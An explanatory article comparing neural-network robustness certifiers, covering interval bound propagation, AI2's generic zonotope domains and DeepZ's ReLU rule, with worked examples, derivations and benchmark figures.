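# Scalability of neural-network certifiers: zonotope, linear-approximation and GPU methods compared

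## What does a certifier prove, and how are its precision and runtime measured?

A neural network that classifies images takes the pixel values, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and returns one label from a fixed list. Very small changes to the image can change the label. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph that a network correctly labels as a car. Brightening every pixel by 1/255, one step on the scale ordinary image files use, makes the network label it a bird. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. A neural-network certifier is a program that tries to prove that a stated region of inputs contains no adversarial examples. Many papers call it a "verifier" or "analyser".

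Scalable certifiers mostly target ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer plus a constant, z = w·x + b. Hidden neurons then apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Neurons in a fully connected layer take input from the whole previous layer, while those in a convolutional layer each take input from a small patch and share the same weights across positions. The last layer has one neuron per label, and the network predicts the label with the largest value.

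### Local robustness, soundness and completeness

Nearly all the experiments concern local robustness. For an image x₀ that the network N labels k, the L∞ ball of radius ε contains every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, so all pixels can change at once and independently. The network is robust on that ball if N(x)ₖ − N(x)ⱼ > 0 for every x in the ball and every other label j. With ten labels, a certifier therefore needs a positive lower bound on each of nine differences. The result is local because it covers only the ball around one image.

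Testing cannot do this job, because the balls contain too many images. Each greyscale image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that even two possible values per pixel would give 2^784 images, a number with 237 digits. CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per image. Müller and colleagues count 3^3072 images at ε = 1/255, because each value can drop one step, stay the same or rise one step. Attack programs search such balls for a wrongly labelled image and often find one, but a failed search does not prove that none exists.

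A certifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete certifier may also answer "unknown", which leaves the user unsure whether the network has a real weakness or the certifier's bounds were too loose. Terminology varies between papers. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) uses "false positive" for a true property that an incomplete certifier fails to prove, which is a failure of precision, not soundness.

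Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so a proof about real numbers may not hold for the network as a machine runs it. A certifier is *floating-point sound* if its proofs still hold with these rounding errors. Several well-known certifiers are sound only for exact real-number arithmetic.

### Why complete certification is hard

Verification would be easy without ReLUs because the whole network would reduce to a single linear function. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that each verification question then becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

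A ReLU is not linear, but it behaves as one of two linear functions: the identity when its input is positive (active), and zero when its input is negative (inactive). *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes case splitting, the direct way to handle this. Case splitting fixes every ReLU as active or inactive, solves the resulting linear program, and repeats for the other combinations. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. The networks in that work, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, have 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. The Reluplex algorithm handled networks of this size by setting the ReLU constraints aside at first and splitting only when necessary.

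Such techniques have a theoretical limit, because *Reluplex* (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a violating input exists. One exact run of the network is enough to check a proposed violation, but nobody knows a comparably short check that no violation exists, which is what a certifier must prove. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness even for networks only four neurons wide.

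A recent construction makes the hardness easy to see. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns a logic puzzle into a network with one hidden layer. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether true/false values exist that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three literals (variables or their negations). Every variable becomes an input in [0, 1], and every clause becomes four ReLUs:

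- Three units, one per literal, each add 1/3 to the output when their literal is true and 0 when it is false.
- The fourth unit subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k ≥ 1 of the literals are true.

A satisfied clause thus adds k/3 − (k − 1)/3 = 1/3, and a false clause adds nothing. Fractional inputs cannot raise the maximum output, because rounding each one to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. For m clauses, the maximum is (m − u)/3, where u is the fewest clauses that an assignment can leave false. A complete certifier that could decide whether the output always stays at or below (m − 1)/3 would therefore also decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

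Soltanalian shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not remove this worst-case hardness. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ on every weight and bias, no sound and complete certifier has polynomial expected runtime for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. The theorem concerns worst-case starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to certify.

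Older accounts often say that exact verification must take exponential time. That claim relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, and it lost this support in October 2026, when OpenAI published a refutation found by one of its models. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's runtime for n variables as roughly exp(n/√log n). According to *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, the proof passed a machine check in the proof language Lean, and the algorithm is still not polynomial, so P versus NP stays open. Nobody has yet found a polynomial-time complete certifier, and finding one would prove P = NP.

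Incomplete certifiers avoid the problem by computing a larger set that contains all the true outputs but is much easier to handle. If the larger set contains no violation, neither does the true one.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Singh and colleagues explain their certifier DeepPoly on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. They write every neuron as two variables, one before and one after its ReLU:

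- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄)
- x₇ = x₅ + x₆ and x₈ = x₅ − x₆
- x₉ = ReLU(x₇) and x₁₀ = ReLU(x₈)
- outputs x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and x₁₂ = x₁₀

The task is to prove that x₁₁ > x₁₂ for every input in the square. This is a small robustness problem with two pixels and two labels. The property holds because x₁₁ − x₁₂ = x₉ + 1 and x₉ is never negative.

The simplest certifier uses interval bound propagation, which computes a separate lower and upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight; the upper bound does the reverse. In matrix form, the new bounds are l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where W⁺ holds the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones and b the biases. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0,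 u)]. The pass takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times.

| Variable | Range from interval propagation | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₅, x₆ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₇, x₉ | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x₈ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₁₀ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x₁₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ − x₁₂ | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

The output ranges [1, 7] and [0, 2] overlap, so the proof fails and the answer is "unknown".

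This happens because intervals do not record how neurons depend on each other. The bound x₇ ≤ 4 comes from adding the maximum values x₅ = 2 and x₆ = 2, but x₅ reaches 2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, and x₆ only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, so no input produces both. The same problem at the output makes the proof fail. The lower bound on x₁₁ uses x₁₀ = 0, while the upper bound on x₁₂ uses x₁₀ = 2, although x₁₀ has only one value for any given input. Tighter ranges for individual neurons would not help, because even the true ranges of the two outputs, [1, 5] and [0, 2], overlap. The certifier has to bound the difference x₁₁ − x₁₂ itself. Substituting the formulas for x₁₁ and x₁₂ before putting in any numbers reduces this difference to x₉ + 1, which lies in [1, 5] even with the loose interval for x₉, so the property holds. Back-substitution repeats this step through every layer to the input. Zonotopes track shared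 dependence in a different way.

The looseness compounds in deeper networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits a more precise certifier across two GPUs and, to reduce communication, uses interval propagation to compute the ranges of some hidden neurons. This moved the output bounds from the single-GPU result by up to 5.64 on a four-layer benchmark network and by up to 792 on a six-layer network of the same width. The bounds stayed sound, but the six-layer bounds were too loose to prove much.

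The example also shows which neurons are difficult for the more precise certifiers. A ReLU is *unstable* if its computed input range contains both negative and positive values. Here x₃, x₄ and x₈ feed unstable ReLUs, while x₇ does not, since its range [0, 4] has no negative part and its ReLU acts as the identity. A certifier can use the exact linear function for a stable ReLU, but for an unstable one it must use a relaxation, a simpler set with straight edges that encloses the bent graph of the function. Each relaxation loses some precision. Because the ranges are computed, a looser certifier makes more neurons unstable, as does a larger ε. On two fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues found fewer unstable neurons with DeepPoly than with their earlier zonotope certifier DeepZ.

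### Reading the reported numbers

Experiments take a set of test images and discard those the network already misclassifies, leaving the *candidates*. The certifier tries to verify one ball for each candidate, and precision is the number or share of candidates it verifies. Singh and colleagues used the first 100 test images for both DeepZ and DeepPoly, so a gap of one percentage point in their tables is about one image. For GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, Müller and colleagues used all 10,000 test images on their medium-sized networks and 1,000 on the largest.

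A certifier's success rate can look different depending on whether it is calculated over all test images or only over the candidates, which are the images the network classifies correctly. GPUPoly verified 244 of 371 candidates on a version of ResNetTiny, a CIFAR10 network with 311,000 neurons, that was built to be easy to certify. That is 66% of the candidates but only 24% of the 1,000 images, because the network misclassified most of the images.

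A verified count is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the properties are true. Attacks give an upper bound on that number, because each adversarial example they find shows that a property is false and that no sound certifier could verify it. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which maintains the ERAN software package containing DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly, reports these bounds next to the results of PRIMA, a slower and more precise certifier. On a small, normally trained MNIST network at ε = 0.12, 980 of 1,000 images were candidates, and at most 746 of those could be robust. PRIMA proved 598 robust and left 148 undecided. It did fairly well, since it verified only 61% of the candidates but at least 80% of those that are robust.

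The radius ε also affects what a verified share means. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight brightness steps in either direction, and ε = 0.3 allows about 76. Müller and colleagues used ε = 1/500 for the CIFAR10 networks that were not trained for provability. That is about half a step, so the original is the only ordinary 8-bit image inside the ball. The proofs still cover every real-valued input in the ball, but they are much weaker than proofs at 8/255, and verified shares at the two radii are not comparable.

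Some papers report mean runtimes and others report medians. The DeepZ and DeepPoly results are means, and each DeepZ run was limited to ten minutes. Müller and colleagues report medians, which don't show that on some of their networks a small share of images took orders of magnitude longer. The hardware also differs. Singh and colleagues ran fully connected networks on a 10-core desktop processor and convolutional ones on a 14-core server processor. GPUPoly ran on an Nvidia Tesla V100 graphics card and was compared with DeepPoly on the 14-core server processor, so the ratio of their runtimes reflects both better algorithms and a much more parallel machine. In the fairest timing comparison in the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues ran four certifiers on a single processor thread because one of them does not parallelise efficiently.

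### Neurons, parameters and names

Certification papers measure network size in neurons, while most other writing about AI counts parameters, the weights and biases. The two counts can differ widely. The MNIST network 6×500, with six fully connected layers of 500 neurons, has about 3,000 neurons and 1.65 million parameters. ConvBig, a convolutional network for the same images, has about sixteen times as many neurons but only 1.97 million parameters, because a convolutional layer reuses one small set of weights at every position. A certifier that handles "a million neurons" has therefore not handled a model that is large by parameter count.

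Papers report different neuron counts for the same network. For the MNIST ConvBig, Singh and colleagues list 34,688 hidden units in the DeepZ paper, and Müller and colleagues list 48,000. The difference probably comes from padding, a border of zeros around the image that makes convolutional layers larger. The layers add up to 48,064 neurons with padding and exactly 34,688 without it, although the DeepZ paper's appendix describes the network as padded. A page from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab lists 48,064 in a table and up to 35,000 in the instructions for running the same network. Smaller mismatches, such as 3,010 against 3,000 for 6×500, arise because only some counts include the ten outputs.

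Networks with the same name may differ between papers. At ε = 0.3, the DeepPoly paper reports that DeepPoly verified 43% of candidates on ConvBig, while Müller and colleagues report that it verified 441 of 487 candidates, or 91%, on a ConvBig at the same radius. Since the certifier and the nominal architecture are the same, the weights are almost certainly different. The training method for ConvSuper, a larger MNIST network, also differs between the same groups of experiments. Certifiers can be ranked reliably only by comparing results from one paper on one set of weights.

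### How training changes what a certifier can prove

The experiments use three kinds of training. *Normal* training adjusts the weights to label the training images correctly, without considering nearby inputs. In *PGD* (projected gradient descent) training, an attack program at each step searches the ball around a training image for an input that the network handles badly, and the network is then trained on that input. The resulting network resists attacks in practice, but PGD training does not guarantee that it will resist every attack.

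*Provable* training puts a certifier inside the training loop. Methods such as DiffAI and CROWN-IBP compute sound bounds on the network's outputs over a ball of inputs, then adjust the weights to improve the worst case within those bounds. (CROWN-IBP is also used as a certifier, and Müller and colleagues treat it as GPUPoly's main competitor.) Training the weights to make quickly computed bounds tight leaves relatively few unstable neurons. As a result, even an imprecise certifier verifies many candidates on these networks, and GPUPoly finishes far sooner.

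DiffAI training makes networks easier to certify but less accurate. Müller and colleagues tested ResNet18, a CIFAR10 network with 558,000 neurons, and found that the PGD-trained version classified 823 of 1,000 test images correctly, while the DiffAI-trained version classified 372 correctly. For ResNetTiny, the figures were 768 with PGD and 371 with DiffAI. Both DiffAI networks mislabeled more than six in ten images, so they are of little use as classifiers even if many of their correct answers can be certified.

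PGD training has a less predictable effect on certification. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ proved more on small convolutional networks trained with PGD than on those trained normally, but that PGD training made no significant difference on their fully connected CIFAR10 networks with ReLUs.

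## Why do general-purpose numerical domains fall short on ReLU networks?

Interval bound propagation is a simple case of abstract interpretation, a method for proving properties of ordinary programs. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented the method as a common framework for program analyses that had seemed unrelated. AI2, the first certifier for networks of practical size, took both the method and its existing shapes from program analysis. The most useful of those shapes, the zonotope, handles a network's weighted sums exactly but loses precision and takes extra time at the ReLUs.

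### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation encloses all possible states at one point in a program in a single shape, then runs the program on that shape. The family of allowed shapes is the *abstract domain*. For each operation f, an *abstract transformer* computes a new shape from the old one, and it is sound if the new shape contains f(x) for every x in the old shape. A chain of sound transformers is also sound, so analyzing a deep network requires only one sound transformer for each kind of operation.

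The shape usually also contains states that the program can never reach, which makes the analysis incomplete. The online introduction *Abstract Interpretation* notes that undecidability rules out complete tools for programs in general. The networks in this comparison have no loops, so that limit does not apply to them.

Program analysis has three classic numerical domains. A box gives each variable its own lower and upper bound. A zonotope writes each variable as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which range over [−1, 1] and can be shared between variables. A convex polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates the weakness of boxes with the points where x = y and x lies between 0 and 1. The smallest box containing them is the unit square, whereas a zonotope describes them exactly as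 x = y = 0.5 + 0.5ε, using one shared noise symbol ε.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) compares the three domains on the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Suppose the next step computes 2x₁ − x₂, and the task is to prove that the result is at least −2.

| Shape | Whole-number points inside | Range of 2x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The four points themselves | 4 | −1 to 2 |
| Polyhedron | 5 | [−1, 2] |
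| Zonotope | 7 | [−2, 2] |
| Box | 9 | [−3, 3] |

The zonotope here is x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃. Subtracting x₂ from 2x₁ gives 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃. Half of the ε₁ term cancels because both variables share ε₁. The box has no shared symbols, so nothing cancels and its proof fails.

### How AI2 handles a ReLU

AI2 was the first sound certifier to handle convolutional networks. It rewrites a network as a sequence of affine maps (weighted sums plus constants) and if-statements. A convolutional layer becomes a large matrix with repeated weights. A ReLU becomes "if xᵢ ≥ 0, change nothing; otherwise set xᵢ to 0". Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, becomes an if-statement with one case for each value in the patch.

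The domain has to supply only three operations: an affine map, a *meet*, which encloses the part of a shape that satisfies a linear condition, and a *join*, which encloses two shapes in one. AI2 takes these from Apron, an existing program-analysis library that offers all three domains. It then goes through a ReLU layer neuron by neuron:

1. Meet the current shape with xᵢ ≥ 0 and, separately, with xᵢ < 0.
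2. Set xᵢ to 0 in the negative part and leave the positive part alone.
3. Join the two parts, and pass the result on to the next neuron.

If the neuron is stable and the meet detects this, one of the two parts is empty and no join is needed. Unstable neurons need the full procedure.

### What a single unstable ReLU costs

The zonotope variable x = 2ε ranges over [−2, 2], like x₃ and x₄ in the small network. For y = ReLU(x), the meet cuts the range of ε at zero. Then y = 2ε in the positive part, where ε lies in [0, 1], and y = 0 in the negative part, where ε lies in [−1, 0].

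A single zonotope must cover both formulas. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010), in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, describe meets and joins they implemented in Apron. When both coefficients of a noise symbol are non-negative, their join for a single variable keeps at most the smaller one. Here the coefficients are 2 and 0, so ε disappears and the join gives y = 1 + η, where η is a new noise symbol. The range [0, 2] is correct, but the relation between y and x is lost. The true value of x − y lies in [−2, 0], while the formulas give 2ε − 1 − η, which ranges over [−4, 2].

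The loss can also be measured by area. With x and y unconnected, the pair can lie anywhere in a rectangle of area 8. The smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph is a triangle of area 2, with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). A zonotope cannot be a triangle, but DeepZ's specialised rule produces a parallelogram of area 4 that contains it.

Real neurons depend on many noise symbols, which also makes the meet less precise. In the small network, x₃ = ε₁ + ε₂. The implemented meet can only narrow the range of each symbol separately, and the condition ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 0 narrows neither, since either symbol can be −1 while the other is 1. The "positive" part therefore still extends down to −2, and joining it with 0 gives [−2, 2], which is wider than the [0, 2] from plain interval propagation. Storing an interval for each variable next to the zonotope, as the program analyser Fluctuat does,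 would restore the range but not the lost dependence. In the worked illustration by Gehr and colleagues, the final zonotope also contains negative values for a ReLU output, so AI2 cannot prove that this output is at least zero.

A better general-purpose meet or join would help only up to a point. Intersecting a zonotope with a linear condition may not produce a zonotope, and Ghorbal and colleagues note that there is no best zonotope enclosing the intersection. Joins have no single best result either. *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) considers a function that returns x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and x − 1 otherwise, with x in [−1, 1]. One join encloses the function's graph loosely but keeps the link between input and output, so it bounds the output minus the input by [−1, 1]. Another encloses the graph more tightly but drops that link, and its bound is [−3,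 3]. The smaller shape gives the worse bound, and a general-purpose join can't determine which shape the later layers will need.

The join is also slow. A ReLU changes one variable, but the join defined by Ghorbal and colleagues goes through every variable and noise symbol in the zonotope. For p variables and m symbols, that is on the order of p × m coefficients per unstable neuron, or p² × m for a layer in which all p neurons are unstable. The joins also create new symbols, which every later step must process. Singh and colleagues blame this operation for both the imprecision and the slowness of AI2.

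### Boxes and polyhedra

With boxes, the three steps take very little computation. The meet cuts [−2, 2] into [−2, 0] and [0, 2], the negative part becomes 0, and the join returns [0, 2], exactly as in interval propagation. This range is as tight as possible for the single neuron, but the bounds become loose in the next weighted sum, as with x₇ ≤ 4 in the small network.

Polyhedra avoid both problems because they can describe the triangle exactly, with the linear inequalities y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.5x + 1. But the number of inequalities can grow quickly, as Singh and colleagues show in the small network. The neuron x₅ has two lower bounds, 0 and x₃, and x₆ has two, 0 and x₄, so their sum x₇ = x₅ + x₆ has the four lower bounds 0, x₃, x₄ and x₃ + x₄. A neuron that adds up p such ReLUs with positive weights can have 2^p lower bounds, which is about a million for p = 20. DeepPoly avoids this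 growth by allowing only one lower and one upper linear bound per variable.

Gehr and colleagues left polyhedra out of their reported comparison because the analysis took several days even on their smallest networks, which had three layers of 20 neurons.

### Sets of zonotopes

AI2 has a fourth option, a *bounded powerset*, which keeps a set of up to N zonotopes instead of one. After a ReLU, it can then store the positive and negative parts separately instead of joining them.

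Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a small network on which this makes the difference. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1]. The two hidden neurons are r = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1), whose input again ranges over [−2, 2], and h = ReLU(3x₂ + 1), which is stable and lies in [1, 4]. The outputs for labels A and B are

- A = r + 1.1h − 3
- B = −r + h + 1.2

and the task is to prove B > A. The difference B − A equals 4.2 − 2r − 0.1h.

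With a single zonotope, the join produces a shape that contains the point r = 2, h = 2, where both outputs equal 1.2, so the proof fails. No input produces that point, since r reaches 2 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where h = 1. With two zonotopes, the certifier can check each part separately. In the negative part, r = 0, so B − A is at least 4.2 − 0.4 = 3.8. In the positive part, r keeps its formula, and B − A becomes 2.1 − 2x₁ + 5.7x₂, which is at least 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds.

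Without a limit on the set, every unstable ReLU could double the number of zonotopes, leading to the same 2ⁿ cases as exact verification. AI2 therefore merges zonotopes whenever the set exceeds N, choosing the pair whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. It still has to pass up to N zonotopes through every layer, which multiplies the computation, and the user has to guess a good N in advance. Anderson and colleagues built their certifier, Charon, partly to automate this choice. Charon learns from training problems which domain to try and where to split the input region.

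### AI2's own results

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on MNIST and CIFAR10, using fully connected networks of seven sizes, from 3×20 to 9×200 (nine layers of 200 neurons), and convolutional networks of up to 53,000 neurons. Each input region was set by a brightening bound δ. Pixels with a value of at least 1 − δ could be brightened to any value up to 1, and all other pixels stayed fixed. On one image of an 8 with δ = 0.085, only 84 of the 784 pixels could change. These regions are not L∞ balls, so the share AI2 verified is weak evidence of how it would perform on L∞ balls with a radius close to δ.

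The evaluation used only ten images per dataset and six values of δ, which gave 60 properties per network. At any one δ, a single image therefore accounts for ten percentage points.

The gap between boxes and zonotopes was large on MNIST. On the convolutional network, boxes proved no properties for δ of 0.025 or more, while zonotopes proved 80% at both 0.025 and 0.045, and every run finished within a minute and a half. On the 9×200 network, boxes proved 11 of 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. The gap was smaller on CIFAR10, where boxes proved 25 properties on the 9×200 network and zonotopes proved 35. On the convolutional CIFAR10 network, runs took up to an hour, and the two domains proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ.

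Sets of zonotopes proved somewhat more properties than a single zonotope, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain on the MNIST 9×200 network. It reports that sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved 45 of 60 properties, two more than a single zonotope. It also states that these sets proved more at each of four values of δ, which would require a total of at least 47. On the fully connected MNIST networks, a single zonotope took less than ten seconds per property on average, and sets of 64 took up to a few minutes.

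The paper's strongest result is its comparison of AI2 with Reluplex, the complete certifier. With a limit of one hour per property, the two systems proved roughly the same properties on MNIST networks of up to 600 neurons. On 6×200, AI2 with sets of 64 proved 57 of 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On 9×200, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none. Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the 9×200 properties, so AI2's 45 is a larger share of the true properties than of all those tested. Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for a property that AI2 had already proved.

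In a last experiment, Gehr and colleagues used AI2 to compare training methods. Starting from each image, they searched for the longest line in the direction of a standard attack that AI2 could certify. Over 20 images, the average length was 0.026 for the normally trained convolutional MNIST network and 0.209 for one trained with PGD. A line needs only one noise symbol at the input and is a much smaller region than a ball, so these lengths are not certified L∞ radii.

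### The case for generic domains

The main advantage of AI2's generic approach, which Singh and colleagues concede, is that it is easier to reason about and to prove sound. A single theorem covers every network that AI2 can express, provided that the domain's affine map, meet and join are sound. Max pooling needed no separate soundness proof because AI2 treats it as an if-statement. Hand-made rules each add another place for a mistake, and the DeepPoly paper has to prove soundness separately for its ReLU rule and for its rule for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth curves that some networks use instead of the ReLU.

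Generic rules are also easy to reuse. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) includes its own implementation of AI2, which runs the same procedure on polytopes (bounded polyhedra), zonotopes or boxes. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) reuses AI2's zonotopes in an analysis that tracks probabilities.

AI2 can treat a function as an if-statement only when it consists of finitely many linear pieces, as ReLU and max pooling do. Sigmoid and tanh have no linear pieces, so AI2 doesn't support them, and certifying networks that use them requires rules designed for those curves.

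## How does a zonotope certifier built for ReLU networks work?

DeepZ, which Singh and colleagues published in 2018, keeps AI2's zonotopes but replaces the meet and join at each ReLU neuron with one short formula. The formula changes only that neuron's output, adds at most one noise symbol, and preserves part of the link between the neuron's input and output. CORA and PyRAT, two certifiers that competed in 2026, still use this formula for ReLUs.

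### Affine forms

A zonotope certifier stores each neuron as an *affine form*:

x = c + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₘeₘ

Here c is the centre, the a's are coefficients, and the e's are the shared noise symbols, each in [−1, 1]. The smallest value of x is c minus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the largest is c plus that sum.

An L∞ ball is already a zonotope. Pixel value i has the form x₀ᵢ + ε·eᵢ, where eᵢ is a symbol unique to that pixel value, so an MNIST image starts with 784 symbols and a CIFAR10 image with 3,072.

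The certifier handles weighted sums exactly, because a weighted sum of affine forms is another affine form. It computes the weighted sum of the centres and, separately, of each symbol's coefficients. This step needs no new symbols and adds no impossible values, although those from earlier layers remain. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) write a whole layer of weighted sums as two matrix products. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns the vector of centres c into Wc + b and the matrix of coefficients G into WG. Graphics processors compute such products very quickly.

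### Deriving the ReLU rule

Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds of a ReLU's input x. If l ≥ 0, the output y is x, and if u ≤ 0, y is 0. The neuron is stable in both cases, and the affine form stays exact. If l < 0 < u, Singh and colleagues enclose the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram bounded by two parallel lines of slope λ and the vertical lines at l and u.

The lower line is y = λx. It passes through the bend of the ReLU at the origin and stays below the graph on both sides for any λ between 0 and 1. The upper line has to clear both ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and λ determines which end it touches:

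- For 0 ≤ λ ≤ u/(u − l), it touches (u, u), so its equation is y = λx + u(1 − λ). The vertical gap between the lines is u(1 − λ), and the area is A₁ = (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows.
- For u/(u − l) ≤ λ ≤ 1, it touches (l, 0), so its equation is y = λ(x − l). The gap is −λl, and the area is A₂ = λ·(−l)·(u − l), which grows with λ.

The area is therefore smallest where the two cases meet, at λ = u/(u − l). That is the slope of the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), so the upper line touches both ends. The gap is then −ul/(u − l). Writing μ for half the gap, the parallelogram is a middle line plus or minus μ, which is an affine form with one new symbol:

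y = λx + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

Substituting the affine form of x into the rule multiplies its coefficients by λ, so y still depends on the inputs. For x = 2e, which ranges over [−2, 2], the rule gives y = e + 0.5 + 0.5e_new. This bounds x − y within [−2, 1], compared with [−4, 2] from AI2's join and a true range of [−2, 0].

The smallest parallelogram has area −ul, twice that of the triangle that encloses the ReLU most tightly. DeepZ, the certifier by Singh and colleagues, still uses the parallelogram, mostly for speed. A parallelogram fits into a single affine form, so the next layer remains a matrix product and a neuron's range remains a simple sum. A triangle needs extra inequalities, so finding a range requires solving an optimisation problem. DeepZ's rule takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols and can process all the neurons of a layer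 in parallel.

### The example network

In the small network from Singh and colleagues, the inputs are x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂. Both first-layer sums range over [−2, 2], so their ReLUs have λ = μ = 0.5. For x₇, which ranges over [−1, 3], λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375.

| Variable | Affine form | Range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | e₁ + e₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₄ | e₁ − e₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₅ | 0.5(e₁ + e₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₃ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
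| x₆ | 0.5(e₁ − e₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₄ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₇ | 1 + e₁ + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄ | [−1, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x₈ | e₂ + 0.5e₃ − 0.5e₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ | 1.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.375(e₃ + e₄ + e₅) | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₀ | 0.5 + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₄ + 0.5e₆ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ − x₁₂ | 2.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.375(e₃ + e₄ + e₅) | [0.25, 4] | [1, 3] |

The outputs x₁₁ and x₁₂ have overlapping ranges, [−0.25, 5.5] and [−1, 2]. But subtracting their affine forms cancels the x₁₀ terms and leaves a difference of at least 0.25, which proves the property.

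The zonotope includes negative values for x₅, x₆, x₇ and x₉ that no input can produce. At x = l, the lower line y = λx is below zero, while the real ReLU returns zero. In this example, the analysis loses some precision later as a result. The ReLU of x₇ was stable under interval propagation, but in the zonotope x₇ can be as low as −1, so the ReLU becomes unstable and needs an extra noise symbol, e₅.

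Singh and colleagues prove that DeepZ's rule gives the smallest area in the plane of x and y among the zonotope enclosures that change only the form of y. This "optimal" rule does not always give the best bound at the output. Suppose the first two ReLUs in the example use λ = 0 instead, giving x₅ = 1 + e₃ and x₆ = 1 + e₄. Each parallelogram becomes a rectangle of area 8, twice the minimum. But then x₇ = 2 + e₃ + e₄ lies in [0, 4] and its ReLU is stable, so x₁₁ − x₁₂ = x₉ + 1 lies in [1, 5]. The lower bound of 1 is exact and better than DeepZ's 0.25, though the upper bound is worse. A rule could instead minimise the volume of the whole zonotope, but Singh and colleagues rejected this because it takes too much computation, and such a rule could not treat neurons one at a time.

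### What the noise symbols cost

Every unstable ReLU adds a symbol, which remains through every later layer. The small network starts with two symbols and ends with six. Koller and colleagues note that, in general, the number of symbols is at most the number of inputs plus the number of neurons. For the 6×500 MNIST network, this bound is 784 + 3,000 = 3,784.

Computing WG multiplies the weights by one column of coefficients per symbol, so a zonotope pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the network once for each symbol. Memory also grows with the number of symbols, because a layer stores one coefficient for each neuron-symbol pair. A layer of 10,000 neurons with 10,000 symbols has 100 million coefficients, which need 800 megabytes in double precision.

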